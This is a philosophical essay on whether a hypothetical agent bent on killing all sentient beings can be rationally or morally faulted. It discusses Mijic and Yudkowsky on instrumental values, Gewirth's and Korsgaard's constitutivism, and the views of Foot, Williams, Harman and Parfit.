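Spinoza and Rand both gave survival a special place. In 2008 Roko Mijic, a graduate student who wrote about the future of technology, proposed a broader standard based on what he called "universal instrumental values" and Bostrom calls convergent instrumental goals. Bostrom was predicting how agents would behave, but Mijic suggested that we ought to adopt these means, including creativity, as our *final* ends. He thought the result would be more objective than a list of goods that humans happen to like, such as health, knowledge and beauty.

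In *Invisible Frameworks* (August 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, criticised the proposal. His simplest objection is that no means is universal. For any button you can describe, there is a possible mind that wants above all not to press it. We might still pick out the buttons that most minds would press, such as one that gives out free energy, but only after deciding how much weight to give each kind of possible mind.

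A more serious problem is that means lose their point when we detach them from ends. Suppose someone finds driving useful for buying chocolate and getting to dinner parties. He then notices that almost every agent needs to travel, decides that travel is a final end, and starts driving around with no destination. Yudkowsky thinks this also counts the same benefit twice, because the trip was valuable for getting the chocolate and is now supposed to have additional value in itself. He suspects that Mijic missed the difficulty because Mijic had considered only means that already appeal to people, such as creativity, and not means like driving, which pass the same test but which nobody is tempted to call sacred.

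Once we have fixed the weights, "How many agents would do this?" has an objective answer, one that doesn't depend on who is asking. But so does "How much health is there in this region?" Yudkowsky compares both with a question that interests his imaginary Pebblesorters, creatures who care only about making heaps with a prime number of pebbles. A Pebblesorter who is shown that 13 times 7 is 91 will give up its plan for a heap of 91. The arithmetic is objective, but it gives a reason to change plans only to those who already care about primes. In the same way, "most agents find this useful" gives a reason only to those who already care about what most agents find useful, and a machine that wants paperclips will treat it as merely a fact about other agents.

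Mijic took Yudkowsky to be assuming that a morality is objectively right only if every possible mind would accept it. No morality could meet this very demanding definition, since someone could write a program that answers "I disagree" to everything. Mijic at first rejected the definition, with some justification, since a calculator that always displays 5 doesn't refute arithmetic. But Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on the definition. He objects that Mijic has given a paperclip machine no reason to change, even though Mijic offered universality as the reason it should.

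The most awkward problem for an ethics meant to condemn the destroyer is deciding which means qualify. One critic pointed out that destroying all agents with different aims seems useful for almost any purpose, since they might get in the way. If so, the proposal would require everyone to adopt an aim very close to the destroyer's.

Another participant replied that this ignores how many resources the task takes. Animals rarely wage war on the rest of their species, because they usually have more productive ways to spend their time. Suppose that an agent has 100 tonnes of steel for making paperclips. Its rivals will take 20 tonnes if it leaves them alone, and killing them all would use up 60. It keeps 80 tonnes by living with them and only 40 by fighting, so it should leave them alone. This is a good reply as long as killing the rivals uses more steel than they would take. If a stronger agent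 could kill its rivals using only 5 tonnes, it would keep 95 by doing so.

The reply also works less well once killing becomes a final end, as it would under Mijic's proposal. Suppose the first agent now values the death of its rivals as much as 50 tonnes of steel. Fighting leaves it with 40 tonnes plus deaths it values at 50, for a total of 90, compared with 80 from peace. Killing was worth only what it saved when it was a means, but an agent that wants it for its own sake will give up steel to do it.

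Agents don't share a goal just because they find the same means useful, even when those means look harmless. In an exchange that Mijic reported on his blog, a critic named Carl imagined one agent that wants as much suffering as possible and another that wants as much pleasure as possible. Both find power useful, but each wants it for agents like itself, and would prefer everyone to have less power if that served its own end better. Mijic answered that he had meant something else, namely that each agent, considered in isolation, would arrive at the same notion of what to do. Kant had already made fun of this kind of agreement in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), with the story of King Francis I, who said that he and his brother Charles were in perfect harmony because they both wanted Milan.

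The destroyer has no instrumental reason to accept Mijic's proposal, because new final ends would distract it from killing. If it accepted anyway, the new ends would give it something to live for after it had killed its last victim, but no new reason to spare that victim.

Mijic eventually conceded most of the argument. He concluded that finding universality compelling is itself a preference, and that an agent could in principle reject any such preference.

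## Deriving respect for others from the commitments of agency

Fear or a love of life can restrain the destroyer only if killing would deprive it of something it wants. Some philosophers think a critic doesn't need to appeal to such wants. They argue that anyone who acts for a purpose is already committed to certain judgments, and that consistency with those judgments requires her to respect other people. This is a form of constitutivism, the view that some requirements bind every agent because accepting them is part of being an agent. If the argument is right, the destroyer contradicts itself whenever it acts. An instrumentalist could then fault the destroyer, because contradictory judgments can't both fit the evidence.

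### Gewirth's argument

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Following the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, we can put it in the agent's own voice:

1. I act for a purpose that I regard as good.
2. I can't generally achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
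3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So other people ought not to interfere with them. In other words, I have rights to them.
5. Being an agent with purposes is enough to give me these rights, so every agent with purposes has them too.

In the first step, "good" means only "worth achieving" by whatever standard the agent uses. A burglar regards breaking into houses as good in this sense. Freedom is control over one's own behaviour through unforced choice. Well-being includes what people need to act at all, such as life, health and food. It also includes what keeps their abilities from shrinking, such as not being robbed, and what expands them, such as education. Gewirth concludes that everyone should act in accord with their own rights and those of the people their actions affect. He calls this the Principle of Generic Consistency.

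Gewirth bases his argument on what an agent must think, given that she is acting, and not on the claim that people have rights because they have needs. So even if every step works, he has shown that all rational agents must accept that everyone has these rights, which is slightly different from showing that everyone has them. That would still be enough to show that the destroyer is inconsistent.

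The destroyer can accept the first step, because it regards a world without other creatures as worth achieving. It can also accept the second and third, since it can't build a weapon if it is starving or imprisoned. It needs freedom and well-being only as means to killing, and only until the attack if the attack will kill it too. But Gewirth doesn't require it to want freedom and well-being for their own sake.

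### From needing something to having a right to it

Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), objects to the fourth step. He agrees that a rational agent must want some measure of freedom and well-being. But he argues that needing these things does not establish a right to them, because a right implies that other people ought not to interfere, and a need does not. He adds that rights presuppose socially established rules, which some societies have lacked, and that claiming a right without such rules would be like presenting a cheque in a society without money.

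The point about social rules seems less damaging. Gewirth notes that slaves have claimed rights against masters with whom they had no agreement, though many of them lived in societies that already had some notion of a right. The gap between needs and rights is more serious. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth tries to close it by supposing that an agent denies having the rights. She must then deny that others ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone. So she must accept that they may interfere, and that it is permissible for her not to have freedom and well-being. But she has already said that she *must* have them, so she contradicts herself.

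There is a contradiction only if "must" and "permissible" refer to the same standard. Martin Golding, one of Gewirth's critics, thought they didn't, because "must" expresses a need and "permissible" expresses a moral licence. Gewirth answers that both refer to what the agent herself requires in order to act. This restores the contradiction but leaves the right with very little content, because by that standard "nobody may stop the destroyer" means only that stopping the destroyer would interfere with its project.

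A chess player, for example, must protect her king to win. By the standard of what she needs, her opponent ought not to attack it, but she doesn't think he is doing anything wrong when he does.

Golding also imagined an amoralist who refuses to talk about rights at all, and so neither claims them nor denies them. Gewirth had raised this objection against himself, and he thinks he can answer it. Suppose that something threatens the amoralist's life and he can save himself only by doing X. If he is even minimally rational, he will accept these judgments in turn:

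- I ought to do X.
- I ought to be free to do X.
- All other people ought at least to refrain from interfering with my doing X.

The amoralist can hardly avoid the first judgment. But that judgment is about what he should do, whereas the last is about what everyone else should do. The middle one seems to connect them only because it is ambiguous. If "I ought to be free" means that he needs to be free, nothing follows about other people's duties. If it means that they should leave him free, he can reject it. The chess player may likewise judge that she ought to castle on her next move without thinking that her opponent ought to let her.

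So the destroyer can think, without contradicting itself, that it ought to guard its weapon and that its victims would be wise to steal it.

### From one agent's claim to everyone's

Suppose the destroyer claims rights anyway, on the grounds that it is stronger than everyone else. Gewirth has a good reply, which he calls the argument from the sufficiency of agency. If the destroyer's rights depend on its strength, it must accept that it would have none if it were weak. But the first four steps apply to weak agents too, so it would still have to claim the same rights. It can't base its claim on anything narrower than being an agent with purposes, which many of its victims are too.

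This would trouble an aristocrat who sincerely believed that his rights came from his birth. Whether it troubles the destroyer depends on what kind of right the destroyer has claimed. If the right rests only on what its holder needs, the destroyer must grant that, by the standard of what each victim needs, nobody may kill that victim. That is true, but the destroyer can accept it and still kill. If a right instead gives other people a reason to hold back regardless of what they want, granting it to everyone would be a real concession, but the destroyer was never committed to claiming such a right. Gewirth needs a right that every agent must claim and that would also restrain an agent that granted it to others, and neither kind of right does both.

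Another difficulty is explaining why the destroyer should claim the goods that agents generally need rather than those its own project needs, such as uranium. Bauhn addresses this in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024), arguing that prudence as Gewirth understands it requires agents to identify with the role of an agent in general. That makes sense for most people, who don't know what they will want in twenty years and so have reason to protect the means to almost anything, but the destroyer already knows what it will want, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

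### Beyleveld's defence

Deryck Beyleveld, who has spent much of his career defending Gewirth's argument, says in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* that many critics, including Bernard Williams, attack an argument Gewirth didn't make. They take Gewirth to say that I should protect my agency because I need it, and they point out that I don't need yours. Beyleveld agrees that this argument would fail.

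His own version starts from the principle that if something is necessary for your end, you ought to pursue it or give up the end. An agent must accept this principle to understand what it is to be an agent. Some conditions, such as being alive, are necessary for acting on any end at all. So an agent, whom he calls Agnes, must accept that she ought to defend these conditions unless she is willing to lose them. Another agent, Brian, must accept the same judgment about himself. Few people dispute this. The disputed claim is that *Agnes* must accept the judgment about Brian and respect it in what she does.

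Beyleveld, in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, offers an argument for this that doesn't go through the sufficiency of agency:

1. To defend the conditions of her agency, Agnes needs Brian not to interfere with them.
2. So she must hold that Brian ought not to interfere.
3. This demand makes sense only if Brian can accept it without implying that he is not an agent.
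4. He can do that only if it doesn't require him to go against what he, as an agent, must accept about himself.
5. So Agnes must accept those judgments about Brian as well.

The third step has some plausibility, since it would be strange to tell a man that he ought, as a reasonable agent, to stop regarding himself as one. But the second step again moves from a need to an "ought". The destroyer needs its victims not to interfere, but it can stop them by locking the door, hiding its weapon or striking first, without telling them that they ought to leave it alone.

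Beyleveld also argues that Agnes must oppose interference with her agency, and that only claiming a right commits her to opposing it. But the chess player opposes the attack on her king as hard as she can without claiming a right against it.

Beyleveld attributes a further objection to Scheuermann. Agnes reasons as the particular agent she is, one who values Agnes's purposes, so it is unclear why her conclusions should cover Brian, who doesn't value those purposes. Beyleveld answers that she can't be this particular agent without being an agent, so she has to regard being an agent as the basis of her claim. This doesn't seem to follow. Agnes can't be Tom's mother without being a mother, but her reason for fetching Tom from school is that he is *her* son, and she needn't fetch other people's children.

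Beyleveld also offers a more modest argument. He argues that even if agents can consistently care only about their own agency, anyone who already believes in treating all agents with equal concern must accept Gewirth's principle. He applies this to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose first article says that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. This may be a good argument against governments that endorse the declaration and then ignore it, but it doesn't apply to the destroyer, who has never endorsed equal concern for all agents.

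### Korsgaard on reflection and humanity

Christine Korsgaard begins her argument with the ability to step back from one's own desires. In *The Sources of Normativity*, first given as lectures in 1992, she says that a lower animal's desires are its will. Humans can notice a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. They can't settle this by consulting another desire, because they can question that one too. They need a principle, and if they are free, nobody else can impose it on them.

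The principle an agent adopts reflects how she thinks of herself, which Korsgaard calls her practical identity. For example, a psychiatrist has a reason to keep her patients' secrets because that is part of being a psychiatrist. Most people have many such identities, as friends, parents, citizens or members of a religion.

Korsgaard then argues that we must each value our own humanity, by which she means our nature as reflective beings who need reasons. A psychiatrist could give up psychiatry, but because she is human in this sense, she would still need *some* conception of herself to have any reason to act. So if she thinks anything is worth doing, she must value the humanity that gives her reasons.

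The destroyer might reflect on its desire, endorse it and think of itself as the one who will empty the world. Korsgaard admits that the early part of her argument allows for this, since an agent could be guided by the law of an egoist, or of a "wanton" who treats each passing desire as a reason. She also says an obligation is unconditional when violating it would make someone lose an identity so important to her that she would rather be dead. A destroyer that felt this way about its mission would seem to have an unconditional obligation to kill.

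The appeal to humanity is meant to correct this by giving every agent an identity that its other identities depend on. But something can be the source of value for a person without being valuable to him. A man's hunger makes a sandwich worth having, but he may still wish he never got hungry. The destroyer might value its capacity for reflection only as a means of planning attacks.

Korsgaard also accepts that valuing my own humanity doesn't by itself give me obligations to other people. To derive those obligations, she argues that reasons are public. If you are hurting a stranger and she cries "Stop!", Korsgaard says, you hear words rather than noise, and in understanding them you acknowledge that she is giving you a reason. The destroyer would understand what the stranger wants and why, but it need not take this as a reason to stop. A union negotiator can likewise understand exactly why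 the company wants to cut wages without taking this as a reason to accept less.

### Whether the destroyer could will its aim universally

Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) puts more weight on what it takes to be a single agent. She argues that we can't avoid acting, and that an action is mine only if it comes from me as a whole and not from some impulse in me. If I acted on each impulse, with no principle covering more than the present case, nothing would distinguish me from a series of impulses. So I have to unify myself by acting on principles that I can will as universal laws. Leffler (2024) explains in *Rationality, Shmationality* that Korsgaard thinks this requirement, Kant's categorical imperative, is part of what makes us agents.

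In *The Sources of Normativity* she shows how the test works by comparing three maxims (a maxim states what someone will do and why), adapted from an example of Plato's:

- I will keep my weapon, because I want it for myself.
- I will refuse to return your weapon, because I want it for myself.
- I will refuse to return your weapon, because you have gone mad and may hurt someone.

Only the second is bad. It has the same purpose as the first and the same action as the third, so the fault must lie in how the action and the purpose fit together.

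The destroyer's maxim might be "I will kill other sentient creatures whenever I can, in order to empty the world of them." This maxim applies to every case of its kind, and having one final end makes the destroyer more unified than most people. It is less clear whether the destroyer could will that everybody act on it. Kant's standard example of a maxim that fails this test is borrowing money on a promise one doesn't intend to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the borrower wouldn't get the money.

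Universal killing wouldn't frustrate the destroyer in that way. Suppose there are ten others, and it has a 50% chance of killing them all by itself and a 50% chance of killing none. On average, five survive. If all eleven tried to kill one another until at most one was left, no more than one of the ten would survive. The destroyer might well die in the fighting, but it values its life only as a means, so by its own standard the outcome with fewer survivors is better. Its maxim would fail as the borrower's does if it planned to win its victims' trust with false promises, but it could pass the test by attacking openly.

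Korsgaard's stronger principle, which she calls the moral law, rules out any maxim that could not be part of a scheme of cooperation acceptable to every rational being. The destroyer's maxim fails that test. But she says the argument for the categorical imperative doesn't establish the moral law, because establishing it also requires an agent to think of herself as a citizen of a community of all rational beings. The destroyer doesn't think of itself this way, and neither does Gibbard's coherent Caligula.

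### Victims that are not agents

The destroyer wants to kill cows and newborn babies as well as people who can reflect on their principles. Gewirth assigns rights to "prospective purposive agents". *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* explains that this includes someone in a deep sleep, who still has goals and will act on them again. A cow probably doesn't qualify, because Gewirth defines an agent as someone who can control her behaviour by unforced choice, knowing the relevant circumstances. He gives reduced rights to beings with only some of an agent's abilities.

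Beyleveld at first accepted this, but now thinks it was a mistake and relies on precaution instead. Agnes can't be certain which other beings are agents. Treating an agent as a mere thing would violate its rights, but the opposite mistake would violate nobody's. So she should treat anything that behaves like an agent as one. She also has some duties to creatures that don't seem to be agents, because they have interests that would matter if they were. This gives the cow some protection, but only because she might be an agent, which isn't usually why people object to killing cows.

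Kant had a similar problem with animals. He thought we should be kind to them, but that we owe this to ourselves and not to the animals. *The place of animals in Kantian ethics* (Birch, 2019) says that Kantian ethics has "struggled terribly" to explain how we could owe animals anything.

In *Précis of fellow creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) argues that when we act rationally, we regard ourselves as ends in two ways. Actively, we see ourselves as able to make laws for ourselves and others through our choices, which other animals can't do. Passively, we see ourselves as creatures whose good is worth pursuing. The passive view rests only on the fact that things can be good or bad for us, which is also true of a cow. As Sebo (2019) puts it, if you value anything at all, you must value all sentient beings as ends.

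This would cover all of the destroyer's victims. It would cover painless killing too, because Korsgaard thinks a creature's good lies in functioning well, which is essentially the same thing as its life, and not in pleasure. She also holds that nothing is good unless it is good *for* someone, so the destroyer couldn't defend its project by saying that a lifeless world would be better in itself.

Her argument is most persuasive when it starts from ordinary self-concern. A woman who takes an aspirin because her head hurts treats her own pain as something that matters, and we can fairly ask why a cow's pain shouldn't matter too. But the destroyer takes an aspirin only because a headache would make it worse at destroying things. It doesn't think its own good is worth pursuing for its own sake, so it has no such judgment to extend to the cow.

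### Why be an agent?

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) raises an objection to constitutivism that applies even if all the earlier steps work. Leffler explains it by comparing agency to chess. Chess has rules, and players aim to win, but this gives no reason to play to someone who would rather do something else. Similarly, even if respect for others is part of being an agent, one can ask why anyone should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", a being very much like an agent but without that commitment. A destroyer could accept that it isn't a true agent and go on killing.

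Many constitutivists reply that agency differs from chess because nobody can quit being an agent. Deciding to stop is something an agent does, so nobody can ask from outside agency whether to join. Enoch answers that someone who can't leave a game can still play it half-heartedly, without making its aims his own. For example, a conscript who can't leave the army may still have no reason to want it to win.

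Beyleveld replies instead that a shmagent that pursues purposes is an agent, since he defines an agent as anyone who voluntarily pursues purposes. He claims that people who reject Gewirth's principle misunderstand what they are but remain agents. If rejecting the principle ended their agency, no agent could act wrongly. Someone who asks for a reason to care about this misunderstanding is already treating herself as an agent, so she can't coherently reject the commitments of being one.

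This is a good reply on behalf of an instrumentalist critic. If the destroyer's judgments contradicted one another, that would be a fault whether or not the destroyer cared. But Beyleveld first has to show that the judgments are contradictory, and the problem of inferring rights from needs remains.

One of Leffler's two newer versions of Enoch's objection concerns beings that were never agents in the constitutivist's sense and so have nothing to escape. He imagines Martians who move when a desire and a belief together cause them to, and who have no commitment to the categorical imperative. They are intelligent, they deliberate, and they prefer some things to others. He argues that moral requirements should apply to them too, but that constitutivists can't explain why. The destroyer might be like these Martians, with a single desire and accurate beliefs about weapons. Korsgaard would then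 have to show that it has a hidden commitment to the categorical imperative, or admit that her argument doesn't apply to it.

Leffler's other version is aimed at constitutivists who say we should be agents because agency is valuable. Even if it is, being a shmagent might be just as valuable. Suppose a murderer comes to the door every Tuesday looking for your friend, and the categorical imperative forbids you to lie to him. You would do better to be a shmagent who follows the categorical imperative every day except Tuesday. In the destroyer's case, everyone else would be better off if it were too disunified to ever carry out a plan.

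These objections give instrumentalists little advantage, because Leffler's main target is constitutivism about rationality itself. He imagines someone who follows the norm of taking the necessary means to her ends except at 2 a.m. on Tuesdays. She would behave almost exactly like everyone else. If we can't appeal to the nature of agency to show that the usual norm binds her, instrumentalists can't defend their own standard that way either.

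In *One and the Same Reason*, Walden (2011) accepts that some requirements of agency might not bind all rational creatures. He thinks that human beings make agency what it is through what they do, and that being an agent commits each of them to negotiating with the others over how to act. A human destroyer who refused to negotiate would violate this requirement. A Martian might be bound only by the more general norms that Walden thinks are part of reasoning, though he believes these already come close to some of Kant's formulas.

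### Means that every agent needs

Sharon Street objects to the "must" in "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity". It might express a fact about reasons that holds independently of anyone's mind, but constitutivists hoped to do without such facts. Or it might only follow from the meaning of "agent", as the "must" in "to be a parent, you must have a child" follows from the meaning of "parent". The claim about parents is true, but it doesn't give childless people a reason to have children.

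One Kantian reply is that the "must" can be instrumental. Most instrumental reasons depend on a particular want, such as thirst. But some means, such as being alive and having some freedom, are necessary for pursuing any end. Anyone who has an end therefore has a reason to secure these means. This reason is categorical as well as instrumental, because it doesn't depend on which end the person has. Street can't easily object, because she accepts that we have reason to take the means to our ends.

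This reply would suit an instrumentalist critic because it uses no standard that instrumentalists reject. But it gives the destroyer a reason to protect only its own life and freedom, which it will use to kill.

To protect the victims, Kantians need a further argument that extends from the agent's own life to the lives of others, such as Gewirth's argument from the sufficiency of agency. That argument may well show that what holds for one agent holds for all, so that each victim has a reason to keep itself alive, just as the destroyer does. The destroyer can accept this and still have no reason to spare them.

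## Condemning an agent that makes no mistake of reasoning

None of the arguments so far has shown that the destructive agent makes a mistake. Suppose, then, that it makes none, so its beliefs fit the evidence and it takes the best means it can find, yet it continues to kill. Philosophers who accept this description still disagree about which criticisms of the agent are true.

### A rule the destroyer has no reason to obey

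In 1972 Foot thought we could still say that an agent that makes no mistake of reasoning acts wrongly, because moral rules, like a club's rules, apply to people who don't care about them. Hauptli (2013), in *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*, quotes another of her examples, the rule of etiquette that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person. The rule applies to a man who thinks it is nonsense, even though he might be right that he has no reason to follow it.

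So the destroyer morally ought to stop but may have no reason to. Foot suggests that if this sounds impossible, it may be because people teach moral rules much more strictly than rules of etiquette. Someone can feel that morality is inescapable without being able to say what makes it so, just as she can feel as if she is falling without believing that she is moving downwards.

This seems to put mass murder on a level with a badly worded reply. Foot answers that moral rules and rules of etiquette apply to people in the same way, but their importance depends on what people care about. Many will fight hard for liberty and justice, but it is hard to imagine anyone giving up much for table manners. That is fair, but it means the verdict is serious only because the people who give it care about the matter, and the destroyer can accept that they care without sharing their concern.

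It is also unclear why moral rules should cover the destroyer. The club member who resigns tomorrow is still a member today, but the destroyer never joined anything. Neither did the man-eating tiger, and we don't say that the tiger acts wrongly. Foot could answer that the destroyer, unlike the tiger, can understand a moral rule. This fits how people judge invaders who never accepted the morality of the country they invade. But a club could also declare that its rules applied to everyone in town, and the townspeople would then count as breaking them every day. On Foot's account, morality differs from the club's rules mainly in how many people care about it.

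### Merciless, but without a reason to stop

Williams thinks we can criticize such an agent in many ways without claiming that it has a reason to change. In *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1989), he describes a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. Nothing in the man's motives would lead him to treat her better, however carefully he thought it over. We can still call him selfish, brutal and ungrateful, and say that things would be better if he were nicer. Williams objects only to the further claim that the man has a *reason* to be nicer. We can call a destroyer "merciless" even if it kills painlessly and takes no pleasure in it, though "cruel" may not be quite the right word.

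T. M. Scanlon objects in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that these words already imply claims about reasons. If the husband is inconsiderate, he fails to see something, presumably that his wife's feelings give him a reason to behave differently. If her feelings give him no such reason, why is it a defect in him not to see one?

Williams could reply that we often call things defective because they don't serve our own concerns. A gardener calls soil poor because little will grow in it, although the soil has no reason to improve. This would explain calling the husband bad to live with. But people who call him brutal usually think they are criticising him in a way that nobody criticises soil, so Scanlon seems to have found something Williams leaves out.

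Williams has an account of why we blame people who seem to have no reason to act better. Most people want to be respected by people they respect. Blaming a man can appeal to this wish, and may give him a reason to change that he didn't clearly have before. The destroyer wants nobody's respect, except perhaps as a way to get closer to its victims, so blame can't work on it in this way.

### Where "ought" gives out

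Foot would say that the destroyer ought not to kill, but Gilbert Harman thinks even this is a misuse of words. In *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish edition of a 1975 paper, Harman (2015) distinguishes calling someone evil or an act wrong from making what he calls inner judgments, such as "he ought not to have done it" and "it was wrong *of him* to do it". An inner judgment implies that the person has reasons to act otherwise and that the speaker endorses those reasons.

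Harman imagines a contented employee of a company of murderers who was raised to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. His next job is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. If we tried to argue him out of it on moral grounds, he would only laugh. Harman would call him a criminal and set the police on him, but wouldn't say that he morally ought not to kill Ortcutt. Harman takes the same view of beings from space who care nothing for human life. We would resist them as terrible enemies, and perhaps destroy them, without thinking that they were failing to do what they ought.

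"Ought" has several uses, and Harman objects to only one of them here. Applied to the destroyer, they are:

- **Expectation:** it ought to arrive by midnight, according to our informant.
- **Rationality:** it ought to come in by the back door, where nobody is watching.
- **Evaluation of a situation:** it ought not to be the case that anyone goes around killing everybody.
- **Moral requirement:** it ought not to kill us.

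Harman accepts all of these except the moral requirement, because that one says something about how the destroyer itself stands to the act.

Part of Harman's evidence is that "Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews" sounds odd. To him it sounds too weak. He thinks this is because moral considerations couldn't have moved Hitler, and he uses a charitable story about Stalin to argue that the enormity of the crime isn't the explanation. In the story, Stalin dreaded killing millions of people but went ahead in anguish because he thought the alternative was even worse. Someone who believed the story could quite naturally say that Stalin ought not to have done it.

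Another explanation is that the Stalin of the story thought he faced a hard choice, so saying what he should have chosen is informative. Nobody in an ordinary conversation doubts what Hitler should have done, so saying it sounds feeble, but it may still be true. Intuitions about such cases also vary. Harman has asked students whether it would be wrong of invulnerable Martians to harm us if they had no reason not to. He treats the question as a test of whether someone is intuitively a relativist, and a student who says it would be wrong need not be confused.

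Harman gets better support from his theory that morality rests on a tacit agreement, in which each person intends to follow certain principles provided that others do too. Such an agreement would explain why most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. For example, they think a doctor mustn't cut up one patient and use his organs to save five others. Rich and poor, strong and weak would all gain from a rule against harming one another. But the rich and strong would lose from a strict duty to help, since they would do most of the helping, so the parties settle for a weaker duty.

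If the moral "ought" refers to such an agreement, it doesn't apply to an agent that never took part. That agent also differs from everyone else by more than custom. Harman (1978) points out that Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, but that a single principle about following local law may explain both. A destructive agent and its victims need not share any principle.

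But people who make rules by bargaining can still apply them to outsiders. Harman says that the agreement may include terms for dealing with outlaws and enemies. He also thinks that people extend their concern to animals, who agreed to nothing, because it would be arbitrary to object to cruelty only when the victims are human. It seems just as arbitrary to say that only murderers who share our principles ought not to kill. Harman would answer that only those murderers have a reason to stop. That answer assumes that reasons come from an agent's goals, desires and intentions. Harman states this assumption openly but leaves its defense for another occasion.

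### Reasons that don't depend on desire

Parfit rejects that assumption. In *On What Matters* (2011), he defends a value-based theory, on which the destroyer has decisive reasons to stop, which outweigh any reasons it has to continue. These reasons are ordinary facts, such as the fact that its victims would suffer or lose lives worth living. The destroyer can reason faultlessly from its aim and still act against these reasons.

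Parfit's best-known argument for this concerns an agent's own pain:

1. Suppose a man knows that some future event will cause him agony, and that he could easily avoid it. Even after thinking clearly about all the facts, he has no desire to avoid it, and avoiding it would serve none of his other desires.
2. On a desire-based theory, he therefore has no reason to avoid it.
3. But he does have a reason, because of what agony is like.
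4. So the desire-based theory is false.

The argument doesn't mention other people, but it helps to support the possibility of reasons that concern them. If agony can give a man a reason regardless of his desires, then the destroyer's indifference to its victims isn't enough to show that their agony gives *it* no reason.

Someone who defends coherent eccentrics, as Street does, will deny the third step. Others will ask what kind of fact Parfit has in mind. We can observe that a man is in agony and that he wants it to stop, but no instrument could detect the further fact that his agony gives a reason to someone who doesn't care about it. Parfit replies that instruments can't detect mathematical facts either. There are infinitely many prime numbers, whether or not anyone can find them in space. He also thinks that people who ask how a reason could fail to move a rational agent confuse what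 counts in favour of an act with what would cause someone to do it.

The comparison with mathematics makes it easier to believe that there could be truths of this sort, but it doesn't show how to establish a particular one. A student who doubts that there are infinitely many primes can follow a short proof from things she already accepts, but the destroyer accepts nothing that implies its victims matter. Parfit can say that this is the destroyer's misfortune and that the truth about reasons doesn't depend on its agreement. A critic who says this can really condemn the destroyer, but only with a faith in such truths that instrumentalists set out to do without.

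### Whether a rule about means can stand alone

An instrumentalist may have to accept rules beyond the instrumental one, even if she doesn't want to. She already accepts that agents ought to take the means to their ends, and Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that this rule depends on others. Korsgaard rejects the empiricist view, which she associates with Hume, that an agent's ends are simply what it most wants. Like Finlay, she holds that a rule can guide people only if they can break it. On the empiricist view nobody can break this one, since anyone who neglects the means must have wanted something else more. Finlay responds by giving up the rule, but Korsgaard keeps it and gives up the empiricist view. She argues that an agent can fail to follow the rule only if the end it is committed to is distinct from whatever moves it at the moment, and the commitment has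 some authority over it. The agent must think that it has a reason to pursue the end.

Korsgaard (1999) shows in *The Myth of Egoism* that if nobody could violate the instrumental principle, "You really ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would no longer be advice. It would only be a prediction that you would go if you understood what the tooth needed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty about reasons. A principle that passes reasons from ends to means gives us reason to take the means only if we already have reason to pursue the end. If it were the only true principle about what we have reason to do, we would have no reason to pursue any end, and so no reasons at all.

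Desire-based theorists can reply that desires supply what is missing, because wanting something gives you a reason to pursue it. This is a claim about ends, but it doesn't favour any end over another. Korsgaard herself states her conclusion in stronger and weaker forms. The strongest is that there must be ends that reason requires us to have, while the weakest is only that *something* must give our ends authority over us. An act of commitment might give them that authority, and the destroyer can commit to its ends as firmly as anyone.

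An instrumentalist could also adopt the wide-scope reading, which treats the rule as a ban on certain combinations of attitudes. Consistency forbids believing both that the shop is open and that it is closed, without requiring either belief. An instrumentalist could likewise say that the hotel guest on the windowsill violates the rule about means, without implying that he ought to want to live. *Do Hypothetical Imperatives Require Categorical Imperatives?*, which defends instrumentalism against the charge of incoherence, rejects Korsgaard's kind of argument both as a reading of Kant and as an account of practical reason.

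Wallace (2001) also casts doubt on the claim that an agent must think she has a reason to pursue her end. He examines arguments that an agent must accept normative principles to act at all, and finds that they fail. People do seem able to pursue things without thinking them worth pursuing. A woman who intends to smoke, against her own judgment, is still incoherent if she needs a lighter but won't look for one.

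Korsgaard may be right that the rule that agents should take the means to their ends needs more explanation than instrumentalists have usually given it. She makes the same complaint about Kant in *How We Can Be Free*. But a complete explanation may be as useful to an agent with destructive goals as to the people it harms.

### Evidence the destroyer has no use for

The instrumentalist's other standard, that beliefs should fit the evidence, is harder for her to defend. She could say it is part of the standard about means, since true beliefs help agents get what they want. W. V. Quine took something like this view when he called the theory of how we ought to form beliefs a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking".

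Thomas Kelly argues against this view in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003). Suppose you are about to see a film and don't want to know how it ends, but someone coming out of the cinema loudly gives the ending away. You now have a strong reason to believe that the film ends that way, even though the belief serves none of your goals and defeats one of them.

A defender of Quine's view might say that everyone has the general goal of believing what is true. Kelly thinks that people have no such goal about most subjects, since there are countless trivial truths that they don't care about. The destroyer lacks this general goal, since it wants to know about explosives but has no use for facts about the moons of a lifeless planet. Is it at fault if it sees clear photographs of three moons and still believes that there are two?

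If the instrumentalist says that the destroyer should follow the evidence even when a false belief would serve its goals better, she has accepted a categorical requirement, one that binds the destroyer whatever it wants. If she denies this, her standard for beliefs is only a special case of her standard for means, and it will sometimes recommend false beliefs. Suppose the evidence gives the destroyer's next attack a 30% chance of success. If the destroyer could convince itself that the chance was 60%, it would keep its nerve and the real chance would rise to 40%, so by the standard for means it should deceive itself.

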